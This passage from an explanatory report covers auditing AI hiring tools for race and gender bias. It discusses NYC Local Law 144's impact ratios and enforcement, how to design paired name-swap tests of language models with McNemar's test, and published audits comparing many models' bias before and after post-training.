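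For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each group. For a tool that gives continuous scores, the auditor uses a "scoring rate" instead:

scoring rate = candidates in the group who score above the median of the whole sample / all candidates in the group

Auditors then calculate impact ratios in the usual way. The city originally proposed comparing average scores instead. A paper also titled *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that neither measure can reliably detect bias, because both miss differences elsewhere in the range of scores. It finds that both can understate bias, in theory and in real recruitment data.

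Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 men and 50 women score above the median. The official ratio is 1.0. But suppose the recruiter interviews only the 20 highest scorers, who are 18 men and 2 women. The ratio that matters to the candidates is then women's interview rate divided by men's, which is 0.11.

The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them. It does not have to cover age, which was the basis of iTutorGroup's automatic rejections and is also at issue in a lawsuit against the software company Workday. It does not have to cover national origin either. If Nadia applied for a job in New York, the audit would count her as white, because the American categories put people of Middle Eastern origin in that group. If a tool marked down every degree from Beirut, the effect might not show up in the published ratios.

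Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although the figure might help a candidate sue under another law.

### Enforcement in New York

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) cites a count by Groves and colleagues, who found only nineteen audits in the law's first six months. That is very few for a city of New York's size, but nobody can calculate a compliance rate from it because there is no list of employers that use such tools, and some employers may have concluded that their tools fell outside the definition.

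The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, with penalties that start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller found enforcement "ineffective".

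Timko and Schmidt describe in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* how the comptroller's staff reached that conclusion. The staff made test complaints to the city's telephone helpline, and most never reached the DCWP. One caller was advised to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The comptroller's staff also checked the DCWP's review of 32 companies. The department had found very little non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and the publication of results. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the check could not show how many other companies had failed to publish a required one.

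The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. This is a weak defence, because candidates can complain only if they know about the tool. The comptroller's office said in a statement reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025) that applicants are often unaware of AI screening. The DCWP accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to start looking for violations that no one had complained about.

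The department has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Stronger enforcement therefore looks more likely than it did in 2025, but there seems to have been no publicised penalty under Local Law 144 since the comptroller's review.

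### People missing from the data

An auditor can calculate ratios only for people whose group is known. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data requirements and data reliability among the main difficulties they faced while building audit software for Local Law 144.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, half of them women, and 200 of each sex leave the question about sex blank. Among those who answer, the tool passes 90 of 300 men and 72 of 300 women, so the ratio for women is 0.80. It also passes 100 of the 400 who did not answer. If those 100 are all men, the true ratio for women is 0.38. If they are all women, men are disadvantaged instead, with a ratio of 0.52. Neither extreme is likely, but applying the 0.80 ratio to all applicants assumes that people who leave the question blank fare like those who answer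 it.

Auditors sometimes guess missing demographic information from names and addresses. Such guesses can distort the results, and Local Law 144 audits may not use them. If a tool passes 30% of one group and 20% of another equally large group, the ratio is 0.67. If auditors then misclassify a random fifth of each group, the measured rates become 28% and 22%, and the ratio rises to 0.79. Wrong guesses can also exaggerate the gap. If the tool marks people down for surnames typical of a group, sorting people by surname picks out the members it harms most and leaves out those with less recognisable names.

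American employers may soon have less reason to collect this information. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending a requirement, in force since 1966, that companies with at least 100 employees report their workforce by sex and race (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The agency argued that the data are unnecessary for enforcement and may encourage discrimination. The proposal would also end the related duties to keep records (Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, 2026). The reports cover employees, so the proposal would not itself remove data on applicants, but an employer that stops recording the sex and race of its staff may well stop asking applicants about them.

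A small employer may never have enough candidates for a useful test. The New York rules therefore allow an audit to use data from other employers in some circumstances, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes. Pooling gives a larger sample but can hide a bad result at one employer. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants and pass 30% of the men. Nine also pass 30% of the women, while the tenth passes 15%. The pooled ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.95, and the tenth employer can publish that figure even though its own ratio is 0.50.

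Selection rates are calculated only from people who applied, so they don't show whether an advertisement discouraged others from applying. Suppose a town has 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women, and an advertisement demanding "a young, dynamic team player" attracts 400 of the men and 100 of the women. If the tool passes 30% of each group, the ratio of their selection rates is 1.0, but 120 men and 30 women get through. An auditor can detect this gap by comparing the applicants with the qualified workforce, but people also decide not to apply because of pay, distance or a better offer, which may have nothing to do with the employer.

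### Eightfold's comparison with language models

Most employers' data are private, so a study by the recruiting-software company Eightfold is unusually informative. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared the company's product, Match Score, with nine general-purpose LLMs on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. All four authors work for Eightfold, which has an interest in showing that employers should buy a specialised product.

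The researchers removed names, locations and contact details from the CVs. They asked each LLM to rate a candidate's fit from the CV and job description, and told it to ignore protected attributes. They measured accuracy against the candidate's actual outcome, counting an on-site interview, an offer or a hire as success. Ranking accuracy, as in the test of the AMAS model, is how often a model ranks a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one. For fairness, they split each model's ratings at the median and reported the lowest impact ratio for any group.

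| Model in Anzenberg and colleagues | Ranking accuracy | Lowest ratio by sex | Lowest ratio by race | Lowest ratio by sex and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4-Maverick | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Deepseek R1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

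Match Score was more accurate than any of the LLMs and had the best ratios for race and for combined groups. Every LLM's ratio fell below 0.8 for at least one combined group. GPT-4o's ratio for race could be above or below 0.8, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.85, but the interval for Llama 3.1-405B lies entirely below 0.8.

The lowest ratio, GPT-4o's 0.77, compares the pass rate of Native American candidates (59%) with that of Asian candidates (77%), not white candidates. White candidates passed at a rate of 69% and Black candidates at 66%, which gives a Black-to-white ratio of 0.96.

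The results for GPT-4o also illustrate the problem of missing data. It passed 74.0% of white women and 69.9% of white men, but only 68.5% of white candidates overall. If the overall figure covered only these women and men, it would fall between their two rates. It probably also includes people who stated their race but not their sex, and GPT-4o probably passed a smaller share of them.

The median split is another weakness. At most half of all candidates can score above a median, yet GPT-4o passed 68% of both men and women, so the researchers almost certainly counted everyone tied at the median as a pass. Few employers invite two-thirds of their applicants, and the study does not report whether Match Score would keep its advantage in a shortlist of the top 5 or 10%.

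Match Score's measured accuracy may also be inflated. The candidates came from the data for Eightfold's own bias audit, so recruiters may have seen their Match Scores before deciding whom to interview. If so, the scores influenced the outcomes they were then used to predict, much as the British visa tool allegedly did. The LLMs didn't have this advantage, and Eightfold had not trained them on hiring records. They are also old by now, so their ratios are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

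The most important omission from the study by Anzenberg and colleagues is error rates by group. They had an outcome for every candidate, so they could have reported how often each model failed successful candidates from each group. Achterhold and colleagues used later employment to compare error rates in the AMAS model. Without those figures, the higher pass rates for Asian candidates have at least two possible explanations. These candidates may have applied for jobs that suited them better, or the LLMs may have given them higher scores for something in their CVs that is irrelevant to the work.

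## Building a paired test for a language model

Eightfold's pass rates could not show whether LLMs favoured Asian candidates or whether those candidates had applied for more suitable jobs. A paired test rules out the second explanation, because the model scores the same application twice with only the signal of group membership changed. The test also works when nobody can read the model's reasoning. Social scientists have used such tests for at least fifty years on human decision-makers, whose reasoning is just as hard to read.

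### Field experiments on employers

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented CVs. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker CVs. In each pair, one CV chosen at random got a name typical of Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other got a name typical of white Americans, such as Emily Walsh. Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. An applicant with a Black name would have needed about eight more years of experience to make up the difference.

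Employers called no one back for 1,103 of the 1,323 advertisements, so most of the advertisements could not show whether employers discriminated. The evidence comes from comparing the 111 advertisements where employers favoured white names with the 46 where they favoured Black names. A paired test of an LLM relies on the same kind of comparison.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reported a much larger experiment, with 83,643 applications for 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, with one Black and one white name in each pair. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

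The results varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Opposite biases could cancel out in an LLM too, which is another reason to examine each type of job separately.

In both experiments, the researchers could not send an employer the same CV under two names because a recruiter might have noticed, so they relied on chance to even out the differences between CVs. An LLM normally keeps nothing between separate requests, so an auditor can submit the same application under both names.

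### Jobs and base applications

The auditor starts with real job postings, preferably the employer's own, because a bias may affect some occupations and not others. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) wanted to cover the American market more broadly, so they drew 6,007 entry-level postings that matched the mix of companies in the 2022 experiment. However, their prompt gave the model only the company, job title, location and date. Employers normally include the job's requirements too, and a model that can compare a CV with them may treat names differently from one that can't.

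The base applications, which the auditor will copy and alter, should be of middling quality. If a model passes 98% of them, a favoured name can raise the pass rate by only two points, and if it rejects almost all of them, a disfavoured name can barely lower the rate. A short trial run will show whether the pass rate has room to rise and fall. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), five models shortlisted 56% of the hiring applications, which is close to ideal. But those applications came from only 12 profiles, so the results may depend on peculiarities of those profiles.

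Using middling applications can also make a bias look larger than it is in practice. Suppose a name changes the decision for one in ten borderline candidates and for nobody else. If 40% of the test applications are borderline, the gap in the test is 4 percentage points, but if only 10% of the employer's real applicants are borderline, the gap across all real applicants is 1 point. An auditor who wants to know how many people the bias affects therefore needs a second test on a random sample of real applications.

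Real applications take more preparation because they contain clues to group membership besides names. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* uses 801 applications for teaching jobs in Texas and creates eight versions of each, one for every combination of four ethnic groups and two sexes. The researchers had to replace names, pronouns, titles and colleges, and remove mentions of a husband or wife.

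Every base application must appear with names from every group. Vohra and Ravikiran broke this rule by accident when they reran part of their test with reworded instructions. In that part, the applications with Black names were weaker than those with white names. They averaged 3.01 out of 5, compared with 3.43 for the others, which looked like a serious bias. Under the original wording, the same applications had already averaged 2.96 and 3.39. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on the same applications, the apparent effect of the new wording disappeared.

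### What names signal

Names are the usual signal because almost every application has one and an auditor can change it without altering the candidate's qualifications. Kline and colleagues counted a first name as distinctive if more than 90% of the people who had it belonged to one group. Bertrand and Mullainathan also asked people in Chicago what they inferred from each name, and dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not recognise them as Black names, even though they were statistically distinctive.

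A model needs its own check because it may not make the same associations as people in Chicago. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* asked each model, in a separate request, to state the applicant's race and gender. The answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time, though some weaker models refused or gave unusable answers. If a model does not recognise the group, finding no gap is not evidence that it treats the group fairly.

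Names also signal social class. In Massachusetts birth records, 92% of white girls with the first names used in the Boston and Chicago experiment had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61% of Black girls with the experiment's names. Employers might therefore have been reacting to class. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared names within each group and found that those associated with better-educated mothers did not get more callbacks. This is some evidence against the class explanation, but they had only nine names per group and about 70 CVs for each male name, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

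A name can also suggest that a candidate is foreign, which complicates the test. If a German employer's model marks down the name Nadia Sarkissian, it may be responding to her Armenian descent, or it may be treating the name as a sign of poor German or a missing work permit. Stating in both copies that the candidate is a German citizen and speaks fluent German makes the last two explanations less likely. The auditor can also add Dutch or Swedish names to see whether other foreign names lower the score too.

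Validated name lists make this easier. Researchers compile them by asking many people what they infer from each name, so an auditor can choose names that clearly signal the intended group and, if the list includes the information, are similar in class or perceived foreignness. Vohra and Ravikiran took 40 full names from a validated American database, five for each combination of four ethnic groups and two sexes, but still could not separate ethnicity from class. An American list is also little help in Germany, where the relevant groups and the associations of their names differ.

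An auditor can report a problem without knowing which association causes it. If a model marks down typically Armenian names because it associates them with being foreign, Armenian applicants still lose interviews.

### Prompt, output and randomness

The auditor should use the employer's own prompt when testing an employer's system, but has to write one when testing a general-purpose model. Gao and colleagues, for example, told each model to act as an HR hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no". Since the wording may affect the result, the auditor should try several versions. One method, from *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, is to have an LLM translate the prompt into a foreign language and back. The auditor should decide in advance which version is the main one, to avoid the temptation to report whichever gives the most striking gap.

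Many recent models can generate reasoning before they answer. Gao and colleagues turned this off where they could, but an employer may leave it on. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, a small advantage for Black names almost disappeared. An auditor should therefore copy the employer's settings as well as the prompt.

The output should also match the employer's system, whether that is a rating, a decision or a ranking. If the auditor has a choice, ratings are usually more sensitive. With their original hiring sample, the smallest difference Vohra and Ravikiran could reliably detect was about 0.05 standard deviations in ratings and 0.22 in rankings. A candidate's place in the list can also affect the result of a ranking test. Some software reports the model's probability of answering "yes", which can reveal a bias that does not change the answer.

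Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the output. Most auditors set it to zero to remove chance, but this does not guarantee identical answers, and two of the services that Vohra and Ravikiran used added randomness of their own. The auditor should therefore send some applications twice, unchanged. If 3% of these identical pairs receive different decisions, chance alone will produce about 60 discordant pairs in a test of 2,000. These should split fairly evenly between the groups, so they would not create a gap but would make a real one harder to detect.

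If the employer uses a higher temperature, the auditor should use it too and run each application several times. Repetition only makes the result for that application more precise, so once the random variation is small, the budget is better spent on new applications and postings.

### Counting discordant pairs

Suppose an auditor tests a payroll employer's model with 2,000 pairs. One copy in each pair has a German name and the other has an Armenian name.

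| | Armenian-named copy passes | Armenian-named copy fails |
|---|---|---|
| German-named copy passes | 1,000 | 90 |
| German-named copy fails | 50 | 860 |

The model passes 1,090 German-named copies (54.5%) and 1,050 Armenian-named copies (52.5%), a gap of 2.0 percentage points in favour of German names. Both copies got the same decision in 1,860 pairs, so the gap comes entirely from the 140 discordant pairs and equals (90 − 50)/2,000.

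If the names made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either side, like a coin toss, and the auditor would expect a split of about 70 to 70. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With *b* discordant pairs favouring the first group and *c* favouring the second, the statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Subtracting 1 makes a small correction for comparing whole-number counts with a smooth curve. Here the statistic is 39²/140, or about 10.9, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Its p-value is about 0.001, so chance would produce a split at least this uneven about once in a thousand tests. With fewer than about 25 discordant pairs, the auditor should calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly.

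If the auditor compared the two selection rates as though they came from different people, z would be only about 1.3 and the p-value about 0.2. Pairing makes the test far more sensitive because it removes the differences between strong and weak candidates. The four-fifths rule would not flag the model either, because the impact ratio in this example is 0.96.

Suppose the auditor had tested only 500 pairs, and 22 favoured German names while 13 favoured Armenian ones. The gap is almost the same, at 1.8 points, but the statistic is 8²/35, or about 1.8, and the p-value is about 0.18. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 points in favour of Armenian names to 4.1 points in favour of German names, compared with 0.8 to 3.2 points in favour of German names in the larger test. The smaller test is compatible with no bias, but also with a larger bias than the one measured in the first test,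 so it does not show that the model is fair.

To avoid this outcome, the auditor should estimate the required sample before starting. If *d* is the expected share of discordant pairs and *g* is the smallest gap worth finding, both written as fractions, then a test with an 80% chance of finding that gap at the 5% level needs roughly

n = 7.8 × d / g²

pairs. With 7% discordant pairs, a gap of 2 points requires about 1,400 pairs and a gap of 1 point about 5,500. With 500 pairs, the auditor could reliably find only gaps of about 3.3 points or more.

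### Reused postings and multiple comparisons

These calculations assume that each pair provides independent evidence. But suppose the 2,000 pairs come from 500 postings, with four pairs for each. If something in one posting makes the model favour German names, it may affect all four pairs, and counting them as four separate pieces of evidence overstates how much the auditor knows. With *m* pairs per posting and a correlation of *r* between their results, the standard error grows by a factor of

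√(1 + (m − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.2, the factor is about 1.26, and the interval for the gap widens to about 0.5 to 3.5 points in favour of German names. If all four pairs always gave the same result, the standard error would double and the gap would no longer be significant.

In practice, the auditor does not need to know the correlation. Gao and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap, which draws postings at random from the sample, allows repeats, and keeps each posting's four pairs together. They recalculated the gap for 2,000 such samples and took the range of the middle 95% of the results. None of their most significant findings changed.

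The same problem arises with anything else the auditor reuses. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* groups its results by original application, because each appears in eight versions. With only a few names per group, a single unusual name could also cause the whole gap. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this by leaving out each name in turn, which barely changed their main results.

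An auditor who tests many models or groups also needs a stricter threshold, just as an auditor comparing selection rates for many jobs does. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so Gao and colleagues required a p-value below 0.0036 for each of their 14 models. Two of their findings on race, with p-values of 0.019 and 0.041, did not meet this threshold. The invented result of 0.001 would meet it, but not the threshold for 60 tests, which is about 0.0008.

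With many tests, the Bonferroni correction can miss real biases. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m and so on, where *m* is now the number of tests. The auditor finds the last p-value below its threshold and reports that result and all those before it. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.20 and 0.60, the first three count as findings, whereas only the first would count under Bonferroni. Kline and colleagues used a related method to identify 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, and would expect about one of the 23 to be a false alarm.

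### Testing a full applicant tracking system

Many employers put CVs through an applicant tracking system rather than straight into an LLM. The system stores applications and may also extract information from each CV, compare it with the job description, rank the candidates and produce a shortlist. Bias can enter at any of these steps, so an auditor has to test the whole system.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) shows how to automate such a test. Most of the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. An LLM first writes CVs with no name, age or other personal details. Some clearly do not fit the job, because a system might wrongly favour some candidates for their personal details as well as wrongly reject others. The LLM then adds different personal details to each CV. Another LLM extracts the skills, education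 and other qualifications, and an embedding model ranks the CVs by their similarity to the job description.

They demonstrated the method on five job orders adapted from real types of job, with 100 base CVs for each and nine altered versions of every CV. The average similarity score changed by less than 0.01 in every version, but candidates moved four or five places in the rankings on average. Small changes in score can greatly affect rank when many candidates have nearly the same score. In the versions that changed the shortlists most, 8 of the 50 people in the five top tens lost their places.

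This movement cannot be attributed to bias, though, because the LLM rewrote the CVs when it added the personal details and may have changed other wording that affected the similarity score. Yashwant and colleagues did not include a control version in which the LLM rewrote the CV without changing the candidate's group. Each altered version also changed two to four characteristics at once, such as sex, age and disability, so the results cannot show which one mattered.

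A more fundamental flaw in the ranking method is that it compares all 100 altered CVs for a job only with each other. Suppose the system takes 0.05 off the score of everyone with a North African name. If all 100 candidates have such names, their order stays the same. The shortlist also always has ten places, so whenever one candidate drops out, another enters. The two counts in McNemar's test are therefore always equal, and the test can never find a bias in who makes the shortlist.

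The auditor can solve this by changing one candidate at a time. They rank the 100 original CVs, then replace one with its altered version and rank them again. If the candidate is in the top ten under one name but not the other, the pair is discordant. After repeating this for every candidate and several jobs, the auditor can use McNemar's test properly.

The auditor should upload the CVs through the same form as real applicants, but in a separate copy of the system. In the live system, an invented candidate could take a real person's place on a shortlist, and software that detects duplicates might merge the two versions of a CV. Saving the extracted information, score and rank for each version helps to locate bias. If the system extracts six years of payroll experience from Nadia's CV under a German name but only four under her own, the bias entered before the ranking.

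## What paired tests have found on race and gender

Audits of how language models score candidates contradict each other on race and gender. Some found that models favor candidates with white or male names, while others found that they favor candidates with Black or female names. The models have changed over the years, and auditors have also given them different tasks and measured bias in different ways.

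### The 85% figure

The best-known result is for embedding models, which score a CV by how similar its text is to a job description. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used 554 publicly available CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put different first names on copies of each CV, had three models rank the copies for every job, and checked whether each group got an equal share of the top 10%. They ran one race test for each model and occupation, 27 in all. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of these tests and Black names in 8.6%. In the gender tests, men's names had the advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. When they compared only men, white names did better than Black names in all 27 tests.

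These percentages are shares of tests, so they don't measure how much worse Black candidates did. Suppose a model gives white names 51% of the top places in every occupation and Black names 49%. If each test covers 100,000 places, the difference will be statistically significant every time. An auditor can then report that the model favours white names in 100% of tests, even though a Black candidate's chance of a top place is only about 4% lower than a white candidate's.

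Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, make the same criticism and use the old data to estimate the size of the disadvantage. For one of the three models, they compared how many white and Black men reached each top 50. The impact ratio, which they calculated by dividing the lower selection rate by the higher, averaged 0.76 and fell below 0.8 in 55% of rankings. Because they put the lower rate on top whichever group it belonged to, chance also pushes the ratio below 1. If a coin toss decided whether each of the 50 places went to a white or a Black man, the ratio would still fall below 0.8 in about 48% of rankings. Coin tosses are only a rough comparison, because copies of the same CV tend to get similar scores, but without a chance baseline of some kind, the 55% does not show how often the model discriminated.

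The choice of names also affected which race the models preferred. In the main test, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in ordinary text as the Black men's names, to reflect the American population. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names instead, the models preferred Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may have reacted to how familiar a name was as well as to race. A Black applicant with an uncommon name would lose places either way. All three models were built on Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

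### Ratings from GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries

Models that answer with a rating gave quite different results. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* reports on eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four versions of Claude, that rated the Texas teaching applications from 1 to 5. They generally rated women slightly higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates slightly higher than white ones. The differences were at most about 0.2 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of the ratings is 0.7 points, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations is 0.07 points, as though one application in 14 got an extra point.

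The researchers then ran further tests on GPT-3.5 to check whether the pattern depended on their setup. They reworded the prompt, withheld the interview transcripts and told the model to follow the EEOC's guidelines. They also replaced the racially diverse Texas school district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to pupils by race. The pattern persisted each time. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the pattern comes from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and try to correct its biases.

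In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied race and gender together by having GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented CVs for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They assigned names and qualifications at random instead of using pairs. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

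Black women scored 0.16 points above white women, while Black men scored 0.30 points below white men. These differences largely cancel out when men and women are combined. The average for all Black candidates was only 0.07 points below the average for all white candidates, so an auditor who compared scores by race alone would have found almost no difference.

GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average difference as small as 0.30 points out of 100 could mean that 6 candidates in 100 lost five points each and the rest lost nothing. With a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of candidates reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than white men. Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than white men, and white women were 1.4 points more likely.

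An and colleagues added four models to the version published in 2025: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. Their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models scored women higher, but only "most" scored Black men lower. It later describes both patterns as consistent across all five, which overstates the evidence on Black men.

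### Fourteen models from 2023 to 2026

Gao and colleagues ran the largest comparison of models, asking each model for a yes-or-no decision on whether to call each candidate. They tested 14 models on race, with 24,024 pairs per model, and 13 of them on gender, with 48,048 pairs per model. The table gives each gap in percentage points and the group it favours. An asterisk marks gaps that are not significant after the Bonferroni correction.

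| Model | Released | Pass rate in race test | Race gap | Discordant pairs favouring white / Black names | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | 2.12 white | 953 / 443 | 1.92 men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | 0.35 Black* | 1,099 / 1,183 | 5.80 women |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | 0.61 Black | 381 / 527 | 1.85 women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | 3.01 Black | 1,460 / 2,183 | 0.84 women |
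| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52% | 0.16 Black* | 428 / 467 | 0.53 women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | 40% | 0.37 Black* | 926 / 1,016 | 0.03 women* |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | 0.16 Black* | 1,382 / 1,421 | 0.68 women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | 1.04 Black | 985 / 1,234 | 2.12 women |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | 0.70 Black | 404 / 571 | 0.41 women |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | 58% | 0.40 Black* | 786 / 881 | not reported |
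| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | 1.04 Black | 543 / 792 | 0.63 women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | 0.14 Black* | 871 / 904 | 0.11 men* |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 53% | 0.67 Black | 193 / 354 | 0.18 women* |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | 1.60 Black | 511 / 895 | 0.67 women |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, which is a year too early, but this does not affect their argument.)

GPT-3.5 favoured white names by about as much as the American employers in the 2022 field experiment did. Seven of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, and none significantly favoured white names. Nine of the 12 later models tested on gender significantly favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini showed neither a racial nor a gender gap.

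Most of these gaps are small relative to the pass rates. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which passed only about a quarter of candidates and favoured women by 5.80 points. It passed roughly 28% of women and 22% of men, giving men an impact ratio of about 0.79, the only one in the table below four-fifths.

GPT-oss-120b passed 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same prompt, postings and kind of profiles. This casts some doubt on the data. Different names can hardly account for that, so something else probably changed between the two runs. Gao and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The gaps may still be sound, since both copies in a pair presumably got the same treatment, but the race gaps come from a much stricter screener than the gender gaps.

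### Does post-training explain the reversal?

Gao and colleagues argue that GPT-3.5 reproduced a bias from its training text. In their account, developers' later post-training first reversed the bias and then, as their methods improved, made models more neutral. This is plausible, but only one of the 14 models dates from 2023. GPT-3.5 was also unusually lenient, rejecting roughly 8% of candidates with white names and 10% of those with Black names. Its gap therefore concerns the weakest applications, while the results for most of the other models concern applications nearer the middle in quality.

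A bigger problem is that GPT-3.5 did not have the same bias in other audits:

| Audit of GPT-3.5 | Task | Women compared with men | Black candidates compared with white candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate teachers from 1 to 5 | Higher | Higher |
| An and colleagues | Rate entry-level candidates from 0 to 100 | Higher | Women higher, men lower |
| Gao and colleagues | Pass or reject entry-level candidates | Lower | Lower |

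OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, and the audits may not have used the same one. Still, if the direction of bias can change this much with the task, testing a single prompt is not enough to show that it changed between model generations. Gao and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning where they could, so their results may not apply to employers that leave it on.

As further evidence, Gao and colleagues report that models favouring Black names also tend to favour women, as one would expect if post-training pushed both preferences in the same direction. This pattern depends entirely on GPT-3.5. The correlation is about 0.3 across the 13 models with both gaps but about −0.07 without GPT-3.5, so the two gaps are almost uncorrelated among the later models. The supposed move towards neutrality is also hard to see outside OpenAI's models, since GLM-5.1, the newest in the table,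 has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) provides a more direct test by comparing ten models before and after post-training, using models whose developers had released both versions. Each model repeatedly chose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, and the researchers varied the name of one candidate. On average, post-training shifted the choices by about 1.5 percentage points towards Black candidates and 1.1 points towards women.

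Without Gemma 3 and Granite 4, the average shift on race is close to zero. Before post-training, Gemma 3 disfavoured Black candidates by 7.1 points and Granite 4 by 6.5 points. Afterwards, Gemma 3 was almost neutral and Granite 4 favoured Black candidates by 1.0 point. The average shift towards women is a little more robust, but it falls to 0.5 points without Nemotron Nano 3, whose preference for women grew from 3.3 to 9.8 points. Post-training can therefore change a model's bias substantially, but not in the same direction for every model. All ten models date from 2025 or later, so they cannot show what changed between 2023 and 2024.

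Research on other tasks is also mixed. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) traces how often models infer that a described worker is a woman. The odds were 2.3 times those of the original model after the first stage of post-training and 3.1 times after the last, but stereotypes about which jobs women do persisted. By contrast, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) finds that standard reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, perpetuates bias on public benchmarks. GPT-3.5 had also undergone post-training, so explaining the reversal requires identifying what developers did differently afterwards, which nobody seems to have done yet.

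### Audits of newer models

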